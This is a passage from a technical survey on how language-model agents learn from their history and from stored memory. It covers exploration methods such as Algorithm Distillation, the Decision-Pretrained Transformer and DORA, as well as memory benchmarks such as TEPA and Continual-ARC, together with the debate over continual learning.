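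Ridge regression isn't the best method for the training tasks, because a Bayesian predictor that knew the exact list of training slopes would make smaller errors on them. The networks can handle new tasks because, in the terms of Xie and colleagues' theory, they act as if any slope were possible, even though their training data contained only a finite list.

### Why the ability can appear and then disappear

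In the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, networks needed about 94 training chains to form an induction head. There seems to be a second threshold, estimated at 7,000 chains, above which a network would keep using its induction head however long it was trained. Between these thresholds, networks eventually switched to using stored chains and could no longer handle new ones.

The lower threshold comes from a race between two parts of the network. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever part predicts well first soon provides most of the output, and the other then receives only small corrections and stops improving. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain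 it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near the threshold, the result also depended on the random starting weights. When they trained 64 networks on 94 chains from different starting weights, some formed an induction head early while others had none after 50,000 training steps.

The upper threshold seems to depend on how much the network can store. The time between the formation of the induction head and the switch to memorised chains grew as

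$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}$$

where $K$ is the number of training chains and $K_2^*$ is the upper threshold. Going from 5,000 to 6,000 chains halves the distance to a threshold of 7,000 and so quadruples the wait. The threshold is an extrapolation from this curve, and a second method, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, put it nearer 5,000. In a simplified version of the network, the threshold rose steeply with the space available for representing a chain. A larger network might therefore need more varied training data before it stops memorising, which matters to anyone who wants a large model to learn from its history rather than recall familiar tasks.

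### Algorithm Distillation

An agent's history contains only its own actions and their rewards, not the correct answers that regression prompts include. In-context reinforcement learning means using those rewards to choose better actions without updating the model's weights. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed a way to train models to do this.

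They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks. In one family of tasks, the agent has to find an invisible goal in a dark room, and the goal is in a different place in each task. The algorithm updates its own small network after each batch of attempts, so it wanders at first and eventually walks straight to the goal. Laskin and colleagues saved the whole record, including the early failures, and trained a transformer to predict every action in it:

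$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This is the usual loss for predicting text. The history $h_t$ covers several episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. This matters because the algorithm hardly changes within a single episode, so a model given only one episode at a time can learn to act at a fixed level of skill but not to improve.

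In a new room, the transformer chooses the actions, and the history records them and the rewards they earn. The training records nearly always went from worse attempts to better ones, so after several poor attempts the most likely continuation is a slightly better one. The transformer improved this way on new tasks from the same families, often in fewer episodes than the algorithm it had learned from. Models trained only on expert runs did not improve, because those runs contain no examples of improvement.

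Ortega and colleagues showed that a model that predicts actions can treat its own guesses as the actions of someone who knows the task. Algorithm Distillation largely avoids this problem because the algorithm it imitates had no information about the goal beyond the rewards in its own record. It doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the transformer sees only the last few episodes, while the algorithm had learned from all of them.

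### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a different target in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in the current situation, given that situation and a record of actions and results from the same task. The actions in the record can be random. The experimenters know the best action because they built the task.

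With perfect training, its prediction after a record $D$ is

$$p(a \text{ is best} \mid D) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is best in task } z]$$

where the last factor is 1 if $a$ is the best action in task $z$ and 0 otherwise. A program that draws its action from these probabilities carries out Thompson sampling, a method that draws one possible version of the task in proportion to its current probability and takes the best action for that version.

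In the two-button bandit, one button pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. If button A fails on its first press and button B pays, the chance of these two results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if A is better and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if B is, so the probability that A is better is 0.16/0.52, or 31%. A perfectly trained model would press A with that probability. If A then paid, the probability would rise to 40%. The model explores without being instructed to, because it has learned to choose each button with the probability that it is the better one.

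This training also resembles the remedy Ortega and colleagues proposed, in which an expert reveals the right action but the record contains the actions of someone who doesn't know it. It has the same drawback, since somebody must know the best action for every training task. The link to Thompson sampling also assumes that new tasks come from the same range as the training tasks.

### Rewards that count later attempts

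A model can also learn to explore from rewards alone, if those rewards cover enough of what happens after it explores. In 2016, two groups, led by Duan and by Wang, trained recurrent networks (networks that keep a running summary of their past) on sequences of several episodes of the same task. The summary carried over from one episode to the next, so the network could use what it had found in earlier episodes.

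Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.6, while a risky option gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. In a single episode with one choice, the risky option gives 0.5 on average, so training on single episodes teaches the model to choose the safe option. Over two episodes, choosing the safe option both times gives 1.2. Trying the risky option first gives 1.3 on average, because the model gets 2 in half of the tasks by choosing it again and 0.6 in the other half by switching to the safe option. Whether the model should try the risky option first therefore depends on whether the training reward includes the second episode.

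Cross-episode training of a language model would put earlier attempts at a task into the prompt and reward the model for its total reward over all attempts. An agent that gets two tries at fixing a program could then learn to use the first partly to find out what is wrong. Reward within a single long episode can have a similar effect if early actions get credit for later results.

### Greedy choices before and after reinforcement learning

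Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, took this single-episode route with Gemma 2, a family of Google models of 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. They first measured what went wrong without extra training. On bandits with 10 buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 4 buttons on average and the two larger ones 6.5, even when they wrote out their reasoning. Without reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. The number of buttons tried stopped rising after about ten rounds because the models kept returning to the best one they had found. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45% of them.

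The smallest model also had a frequency bias: it tended to repeat the most common action in its history, even when that action earned little reward. To test this, Schmied and colleagues wrote histories of random choices and then repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-weight model chose the repeated action 96% of the time. The 27-billion-weight model did so only 14% of the time, but it chose greedily instead.

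A further test compared what the 27-billion-weight model wrote with the buttons it chose. The researchers asked it to work through UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus for options that have been tried less often, and then to choose a button. The table gives percentages of all decisions and comes from the version that Schmied and colleagues published in 2026. A greedy choice is the button that looks best among those already tried.

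| Reasoning | Greedy choice | Optimal choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Wrong | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The reasoning was correct in about 90% of decisions according to these figures, though the paper's text gives 87%. When the reasoning was correct, the model still made the greedy choice 64% of the time and the optimal one only 24%. The paper calls this the "knowing-doing gap". It fits the chemistry experiments of Akke and colleagues, where models without tools often wrote that they would explore but then stayed near their earlier choices. Explaining exploration better in the prompt is unlikely to help much if the model already explains it correctly but doesn't act on it.

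Schmied and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning. At each round, a model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and an action. The training program made texts that led to more reward than usual more likely, and subtracted 5 from the reward if the text contained no valid action. In the bandits, a text got credit for all the rewards from that round to the end of the run:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

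Trying an unknown button often yields less reward in that round than pressing the familiar one, so if the program counted only $r_t$, it would tend to train the model not to explore.

The training lowered regret for the 2- and 9-billion-weight models, which tried more of the buttons and acted in line with their reasoning more often. Frequency bias declined but did not disappear, and the models still did not explore as well as they should have. The researchers therefore tested additions such as forcing an occasional random choice during training, and found that examples from an expert and more room for reasoning helped too. The researchers also trained models on tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the situation that follows, unlike in a bandit.

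Networks trained to imitate recorded behaviour show a similar tendency to copy, so Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from the model's original training to predict text. That would explain why rewards reduce it, since a reward depends on what an action achieves rather than how often it appears in the history. Wan and colleagues weakened a related tendency through preference training, without rewards.

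The bandit results are fairly direct evidence of better learning from history, because the weights can't contain which button is best in a new run. But the runs were short and gave a number after every choice, and the researchers say in the 2026 version that they don't consider this training a complete solution. Their prompts held a single run, while those of Monea and colleagues (2024) included several earlier episodes.

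### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

In fields such as medicine, where an untrained model can't be allowed to experiment, a developer may have only records of past decisions. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 Meta model, on such records. The records came from simulated tasks in which they could calculate the best policy.

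In the main task, an agent has an energy level from 0 to 9 and at each step either charges or works. Working at level $s$ earns a reward of $s/9$ and may lower the level by one, while charging carries a small penalty and may raise it by one. The chance that the level changes differs between tasks. The model trained on records from up to 3,200 tasks. In each test, its prompt contained two complete runs of the best policy on the new task, and the model then made its own choices. The table shows the percentage by which the average reward fell below the best possible.

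| Steps per run | Random choices | Llama, no fine-tuning | Llama, fine-tuned | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6 | 15.9 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 15 | 26 |
| 15 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 15 | 43 |

At 15 steps, the original model gained almost nothing from the examples alone, while the fine-tuned model's loss was only a third as large. The fine-tuned model also did well when the chance of a level change was outside the range in the training tasks, with losses of 0 to 7%, though these tests may simply have been easier. When the model was given a noisy reading of the energy level that was right 80% of the time, its loss over ten steps was about 10%, compared with 25% for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer.

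The comparison in the last column is weaker evidence against Lee and colleagues' method than it appears. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian trained the method on runs of the best policy, but it is meant to learn from records that can include poor actions. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model also started with far more training.

It is also unclear how much the fine-tuned model learned from its prompt. The energy tasks are so alike that a single policy stored in the weights could work fairly well in all of them. When the researchers replaced the two expert runs with random ones, the loss rose from about 3% to 20% at five steps, but only from about 15% to 20% at the longer lengths, so the model made some use of the expert runs. At 15 steps, it did far better than the original model even with random runs. Random runs still contain information about how often the level changes, so it's unclear from this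 result whether the rest of the gain came from the prompt or from the weights. A test with no runs in the prompt would help separate the two.

A second task was a dark room of 100 squares in which the agent collects a reward for each step it stays on a hidden goal. The researchers trained the model on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. The prompt contained runs by an agent that knew where the goal was, walked to it and stayed there. The model collected about 87 points in 100 steps, against 92 for that agent. It had to work out the goal's position from a demonstration and go to it, which is much easier than finding the goal by trial and error, as in Algorithm Distillation.

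The accompanying theory explains why more examples can't always make up for poor training. For a single linear attention layer that estimates the value of actions, the squared error has a bound of the form

$$\frac{A}{M} + \frac{B}{N^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of examples in the test prompt, $N$ is the number in each training prompt, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the task. Adding examples at test time shrinks only the term with $M$. The other term comes from weights that training has tuned to prompts of a certain length. Saghafian, in *Preparing AI for Sequential Decision-Making*, names two pieces of work still to do: applying the method to real clinical records and reducing its need for a known best action.

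### Exploration rules outside the model

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and have another program decide when to explore. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) does this by choosing among complete actions. Raising the temperature, the usual way to get more varied output, makes unlikely tokens more likely, but different tokens can still produce the same action, and at high temperatures they often produce an invalid one.

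When their agent explores, the model writes a list of up to 20 possible actions, and the program removes those it has already tried in the same situation. It then scores each remaining action and draws one with probability

$$P(a) \propto e^{\lambda s(a)}, \qquad s(a) = 0.8\,\tilde\mu(a) - 0.2\,\tilde\sigma^2(a)$$

Here $\tilde\mu(a)$ is the mean and $\tilde\sigma^2(a)$ the variance of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the action's tokens, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the list. The higher $\lambda$ is, the more the choices concentrate on the top action. In bandits, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule. In other tasks, the model chooses when to explore and how widely.

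The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B in 500-round runs of the five-option bandit on which GPT-4 had failed. As before, a suffix failure is a run in which the model never picked the best option in the second half.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1% | 82% | 17.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |
| Greedy algorithm | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
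| Llama, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Llama with DORA | 0% | 70% | 28.7 |

Llama on its own did much worse than even the greedy algorithm. A high temperature alone gives most of the improvement, and with 20 runs per method the remaining difference is uncertain. In TextWorld, a set of text games about cooking, the same model scored 39% at temperature 0, 0% at 1.5 and 45% with DORA. A high temperature fails there because every word of a command such as "open the wooden door" has to be right.

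DORA also reduced loops, which Gurjar and colleagues define as taking the same action again in the same situation. With DORA, Llama 3.1 8B looped 185 times in TextWorld, compared with more than 600 times with every prompting method. Part of this reduction is built in, because the program deletes used actions from the list whenever it explores. Scores are better evidence, and they are mixed. DORA beat every prompting method in TextWorld and ScienceWorld for all four models tested, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 54% to 63% in ScienceWorld. But with Llama 3.1 8B in TextWorldExpress, ReAct prompting scored 60% and DORA 53%, and in the long adventure games of Jericho every score stayed below 6%. Choosing at random from the same lists did worse than not exploring at all, so the gains depend on the ranking.

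OLIVIA, the system by Yu and colleagues, does learn during use, but in a separate layer. Just before the model names a tool, the program reads the model's internal numbers $u$, which represent the task and the history so far. Each tool $a$ then gets the score

$$\hat\theta_a^{T} u + \alpha\sqrt{u^{T} A_a^{-1} u}$$

The first term predicts the tool's reward in this situation. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, and its $A_a$ grows each time the agent uses the tool. If $u$ were always the single number 1, the bonus would be $\alpha$ for an unused tool, $\alpha/2$ after three uses and $\alpha/10$ after 99. Unlike the bonus in UCB1, this one depends on the situation, so a tool that the agent has often used on database questions can still get a large bonus on a question about images.

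With Qwen3-4B, this layer raised the score for choosing the right tools from 0.520 with ordinary ReAct prompting to 0.585 on one benchmark, and from 0.272 to 0.366 on another. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing tools. But the agent was told after every step whether its tool was in the reference answer, which a deployed agent would seldom know. In a simulated version with known rewards, the layer made the best choice 98% of the time with feedback at every step and 36% with feedback only at the end.

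The two systems therefore help with different problems. DORA needs no rewards and can get an agent out of a loop, but it learns nothing and requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. OLIVIA can learn which tools work if it gets frequent and accurate feedback. Neither improves how the model itself uses its history, but a developer could add either one to a model that has been trained to learn from its history.

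### From small tasks to general agents

Most of the tests on "unseen" tasks used new versions of familiar ones, such as a different goal in a dark room or a different best button. Success on these tests shows that training can give a model a method for learning from rewards that works with fixed weights, but not that the method works outside that family of tasks. The memorising networks of Raventós and colleagues and of Gibson and colleagues predicted well on their training tasks but failed even on others of exactly the same form.

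The energy task went slightly further by testing settings outside the training range. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar et al., 2025) tried a larger step. It fine-tuned a language model on the model's own attempts at several kinds of information-gathering task, and reported that the model also improved on kinds absent from the training. This transfer to new kinds of task is closer to what a general agent needs, and it fits the finding that varied training favours generalising over recall.

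These training methods are also hard to apply to working agents, which rarely get a reward for each action. Nobody can list the best action for each step of a software project, so the Decision-Pretrained Transformer would have no training target. Algorithm Distillation would need records of an agent that gets steadily better at such projects. Reinforcement learning needs only the final result, but a single success after hundreds of actions gives little information about which of them were useful.

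The language models in these experiments were also small and date from 2023 to 2025. Developers have since trained much larger ones by reinforcement learning on programming and tool use. This training may have taught them to use their histories better, or it may only have given them better habits at the start of a task. Researchers could test this by giving a trained agent an unfamiliar kind of task and shuffling the results in its history, so that each action appears with the outcome of another. An agent that was learning from its history would do worse with the shuffled results, while one that relied on habits from training would do about as well.

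## Tests of agents that store experience between tasks

A model loses its history when a task ends, even if it was trained to learn from that history. An agent might spend 40 steps working out how a company organises its database, then have to work it out again on the next run, which would start with the same weights and an empty history. Stored memory is text that a program keeps outside the prompt and puts back into it on later tasks, so any effect it has on the model is still in-context learning.

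To measure that effect, researchers need a control in which the same model does the same tasks without the stored text. A high score isn't enough, because a strong model may solve most of the tasks without memory.

### The stored-memory cycle

Suppose an agent adds up weekly sales for a company with several offices. Its first total for the Leeds office doesn't match the accountant's figure, because it read 03/04 as March 4 when the office meant 3 April. The lesson then goes through five steps:

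1. Write. The agent writes a note, "Leeds sales file: dates put the day first."
2. Select. It keeps this note and discards that week's total, which no later task will need.
3. Retrieve. A month later, a new task mentions the Leeds sales file. A search program compares the task with the stored notes and returns the closest matches.
4. Insert. The program puts the note in the prompt, and the model reads 05/06 as 5 June without having to find out again.
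5. Revise. In July the office changes its software, and the file now puts the month first. The agent should replace the note.

The fifth step is easy to miss because nothing produces an error. The old note is still about the Leeds sales file, so the search still ranks it first, and 05/06 is a valid date in either order. An agent without memory might look through the file, find 07/25 and conclude that the month comes first, but an agent with the note has less reason to look. If it discovers the change and adds a second note, the next prompt may contain both notes.

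Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers which found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

### Reflections, successful runs and playbooks

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Cassano and colleagues had a model write a short explanation of what went wrong after each failed attempt, and they included it in the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without explanations. On a question-answering test, the agent scored 8 points higher with both the explanation and its last transcript in the prompt than with the transcript alone.

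The method depends on knowing which attempts failed. On one set of programming problems, the model wrote its own tests, and wrong programs often passed them. It scored 77% with reflections and 80% without. Retrying the same task also does not test whether a lesson helps with a different one.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested a GPT-4o-mini agent that saved the complete transcript of every success and retrieved similar ones as examples for new tasks. Compared with a control that used a fixed set of examples supplied at the start, the agent raised success from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, from 55% to 64% in a game about combining ingredients, and from 75% to 79% on database queries. When the researchers also favoured the transcripts that had proved most useful as examples, success on ALFWorld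 reached 93%.

These examples are the agent's own work, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with self-written solutions. Here too a filter removed the failures, so the agent never sees a record of what doesn't work. The agent also needs a reliable signal of success, which these test environments provide but many workplaces don't.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, stores short entries of advice in a "playbook". The model attempts a task in one call, extracts lessons from the attempt in a second, and turns them into new entries in a third. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 59.4% with a playbook and 42.4% without one.

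The researchers avoided rewriting the memory because doing so had lowered accuracy in an earlier method. In one run of that method, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no memory. The researchers call this "context collapse", a term Ott uses for a different problem. A single run can't show how often such sudden losses happen. Gradual losses also add up. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

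*AMBER* (2026) measures such losses within single web tasks, where the agent repeatedly overwrites a running memory. When the environment rejected an invalid action, the rejection was still in memory after two steps in 25.6% of runs and after five steps in 0.8%. The agent that overwrote its memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added to its memory.

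One drawback of adding entries without rewriting old ones is that wrong entries stay. On a task of labelling items in financial reports, the playbook slightly lowered accuracy when the model received no correct answers to learn from.

### Copying errors from memory

Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that retrieve their own past runs, including one that answers questions about hospital records and one that plans driving. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output too. This is useful when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error. The program may then save the new run, leaving two bad examples for later searches to retrieve. Self-conditioning has a similar effect within one history, but a stored error can affect tasks months later.

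A correct record can also mislead an agent if the new task differs from the old one in a way the search didn't detect. Xiong and colleagues found that storing only selected runs and deleting those that had proved unhelpful improved performance by about 10 percentage points on average over storing everything.

Errors can also enter memory when an agent condenses its notes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games and condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. It had guessed from a bar on the screen that it had a limited number of moves. While condensing, it filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and from then on treated it as true. This resembles the mistake that Ortega and colleagues described, but is worse because the guess was labeled as already checked.

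In later runs, the agent stored its rules as scripts instead of prose. It could run a script against the recorded history of the game, and a mismatch would show that the rule was wrong. This works well for rules that make exact predictions, but a note such as "the accountant prefers short reports" is harder to test.

Agents can also fail to use a correct memory. In the hard tier of tasks in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text included the right value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. A test that checks only whether the search finds the right note would overstate the benefit of memory. This result is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' finding because their agents retrieved whole worked examples, which a model can continue in the same form, while a single fact among other notes is easier to overlook.

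### Memories that have gone out of date

The clearest demonstration that an agent can do worse with memory than without it comes from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated an agent that must choose the right tool for a data task. A fixed program made the choices instead of a language model, so that differences in success would come from the memory and not from a model's random variation. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40, and the agent was not told when conditions changed. The phases were a stable phase, one with light changes, a full reversal in which a different tool became the right one, and a return to the earlier conditions.

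The table shows the share of tasks completed during the full reversal. "Append-only" memory keeps every record available. "Last write wins" replaces an old record when a new attempt succeeds. The tasks in the second row use real files and tools, and those in the third require the agent to follow a user's changed preferences.

| Setting | No memory | Append-only | Last write wins | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
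| Simulated tools | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Real files | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| User preferences | 0.84 | 0.14 | – | 0.87 |

In the first two settings, replacing old records didn't help because the program saved only successes. It kept following the old record and failing, so it seldom produced a success to replace that record. The greedy bandit agent gets stuck in much the same way.

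TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, also counts failures. If later evidence has supported a record $s$ times and contradicted it $f$ times, the estimated probability that it still holds is

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The system withdraws a record when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or when its recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second rule matters for well-established records, because a record with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions before $q$ dropped below 0.3. Withdrawn records stay in an archive for checking but no longer reach the prompt. A success rate of 0.95 over 40 tasks means two failures on average. Most came just after the reversal, before the system had enough evidence to withdraw the old record.

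In the preference row, the control agent had no memory but did well because the current session already contained the user's new preference. Over all four phases, the version of TEPA in that test scored 0.91, statistically no different from the control. It avoided the harm of old records but added no measurable benefit.

The simulated program follows whatever the memory contains, whereas a language model might detect that a record is old. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a separate test on facts that newer statements replace. Append-only memory scored 0.58, while TEPA and simple replacement both scored 0.89. On a much longer version, TEPA scored zero and append-only memory scored 0.35. TEPA also has to identify when two statements concern the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels it uses to do this in the simulated tool task, its success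 during the reversal fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) isolates the effect of one outdated statement on a language model. Each prompt contained the current fact and stated which memories were newer. One version also included an unrelated memory, which the other replaced with an obsolete fact. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly with the unrelated memory but only 33 with the obsolete fact. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% to 87.8%. The prompts were the same size, so length can't explain the drop.

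One question was who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. In the current memory, the author was Thomas Kyd, and in the obsolete one it was Pierre Beaumarchais, who really wrote the play. The obsolete memory therefore matched the model's training, which would not be true of an old date format for a sales file. Still, both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the prompt didn't mention Beaumarchais, so training alone wasn't enough to mislead them.

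These results can be combined with a condition from Zhou and colleagues. Memory does more harm than good when

$$\xi\,\eta > b$$

where $\xi$ is the probability that an outdated record reaches the prompt, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent follows it, and $b$ is the benefit from records that are still valid. Qwen2.5 followed the obsolete fact in 41 of 74 cases, so $\eta$ was 55%, while Qwen3's was 12%. If an outdated record reached the prompt in a fifth of tasks, memory would have to gain about 11 percentage points elsewhere to break even with Qwen2.5, but only 2.4 with Qwen3. A stronger model can tolerate a worse memory, provided that it also gets as much benefit from the good records.

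Stored experience can do more harm in tasks with irreversible actions. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that move around a space where some cells are deadly. With an outdated map in memory, a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. Without memory, it succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. Checking each entry before using it made memory safer for all four models tested, though having no memory remained competitive or safer for Claude and Qwen.

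Ranking the newest record first still leaves the contradiction in the prompt. In *StaleBench* (2026), the retrieved text below the top result evidently affected accuracy too. Two systems returned the same top result for every query, yet when the prompt showed no dates, the accuracy of the model reading their results differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another.

### Separating learning from completed tasks

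An agent can complete every task without learning anything by solving each one from scratch. *Continual-ARC* (2026) is a benchmark designed to detect this. The agent receives a stream of small grid puzzles, each with a hidden rule for turning one grid into another. Each puzzle returns later with a new input, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. Each attempt is a separate conversation, so the agent can carry the rule over only in stored memory.

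The score depends on cost. According to *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, each wrong answer and each demonstration adds one unit to the cost, and an unsolved puzzle is assigned the whole budget of 16. Suppose an agent asks for three demonstrations, submits one wrong grid and then the right one, at a cost of 4. If it saves the rule, its cost on the next visit can be almost zero, whereas an agent without memory will probably need about 4 units again. Both agents solve the puzzle on both visits, so only the difference in cost shows that one of them learned. *Continual-ARC* compares an agent's results with those of a version whose memory the experimenters have reset.

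The blog post reports that three existing agent programs running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing with what they chose to store. One of them, hermes-agent, put its stored files in the prompt on nearly all of the 175 return visits, but the files contained general advice. Another never created its store in 600 sessions. When the experimenters told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could have avoided.

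hermes-agent solved the puzzle on only 52% of the 46 return visits where its prompt contained a stored item naming that puzzle, compared with 81% of its other return visits. The agent may have written more notes about the puzzles it found hard, so this gap doesn't show that the notes did harm. A better comparison is between the same program with memory on and off. At low reasoning effort, the program used its code tool 2.7 times per puzzle with memory and 15.4 times without, so the stored advice may have replaced useful work.

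A good rule helps only if the agent loads it into the prompt. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries, chosen before it saw the task. The right rule was loaded on 40 of the 154 visits where it could have helped.

Another benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench*, covers six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasting disease outbreaks. It is separate from Dou and colleagues' CL-bench, which supplies the text a model must learn. Tasks in a field share hidden structure, such as the layout of a database, that an agent can discover as it works. The benchmark measures gain, which Snorkel AI's *continual learning bench* defines as a system's reward minus the reward the same system earns without memory.

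Anthropic used its database task to test its own models. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) deals with how Claude can decide what to store before it knows what it will need. IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a news summary of the research, gives these average scores:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |
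| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |

Agents without any memory already reached more than three quarters of each final score, so 0.838 would be a badly misleading measure of learning. The gain is still substantial, but it comes from one of the six fields. Across the whole benchmark, *Continual Learning Bench* found that leaving earlier tasks in the prompt worked better than dedicated memory systems, though this is only possible until the context window is full.

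Anthropic's research distinguishes between complete session logs, selected notes, organised reference pages, and information that a program puts in the prompt at the start. Between sessions, Claude can correct its notes by comparing them with the logs, which Anthropic calls "dreaming".

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes how Claude corrected a note about the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had to cross a cave from its west entrance to its east exit. It wrongly noted that a building by the entrance was on the east side, so each time it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the cave. It fell from the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town. When the researchers ran the review on the same notes, Claude compared them with the log and corrected the location. It then crossed the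 cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

This note was wrong from the start rather than outdated, but correcting it also depended on a separate record of what had happened. If the agent had kept only the note, it would have had nothing to check it against.

After about 10,000 steps of the game, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 note files and won one badge, while Fable 5 had written ten and won four badges. Qubit reports that Sonnet's notes quickly went out of date, and that the model once spent 17 steps only creating and deleting files. But Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that each model played only one game. Fable 5 is also a much newer model, so it might have won more badges than Sonnet whatever notes it kept.

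In a test with about 350,000 company documents, Claude built a set of linked reference pages in its review sessions. The share of grading criteria it met on 25 questions rose from 13% after 2 sessions to 48% after 128, according to IT之家. Search alone did better, at 54%, and search combined with the pages reached 61%.

### The dispute over continual learning

Continual learning here means that a model's weights change as a result of its work, as a person's brain does. Deployed language models generally don't learn this way. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned earlier. People in the field disagree about whether long prompts and stored notes can make up for the lack of weight changes.

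*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, traces the dispute to June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that November. He described the goal as a very capable learner that enters the economy and learns each job there, rather than a system that already knows them all.

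Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, Amodei said that continual learning might not be a barrier, because the abilities that models acquire in training could generalise widely enough without it.

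Patel takes this possibility seriously in his later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If an employee takes six months to become productive, a model might fit those six months into its context window. He is unsure whether training on huge numbers of simulated tasks can produce a model that learns so well from its prompt. He has doubts because much of what matters in business or politics happens once, takes months to show a result, and can't be replayed thousands of times for training.

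Patel argues that even excellent learning in the prompt would be wasted unless what was learned went back into the weights. Serving millions of users reveals which of a model's mistakes matter in practice, but none of that improves the model itself. The prompt cannot keep growing with every user's experience. Patel also thinks that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalise, whereas a context window holds it more like a memorised table.

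Stored notes partly address this because agents can share them and retrieve a few at a time, so the prompt needn't contain everything. Sharing takes some care, though. Lorica describes agents that kept only 41 of 57 required facts when they updated one table at the same time, but kept all 57 when each contract had its own page. Notes are also easier than weights to inspect, correct and undo.

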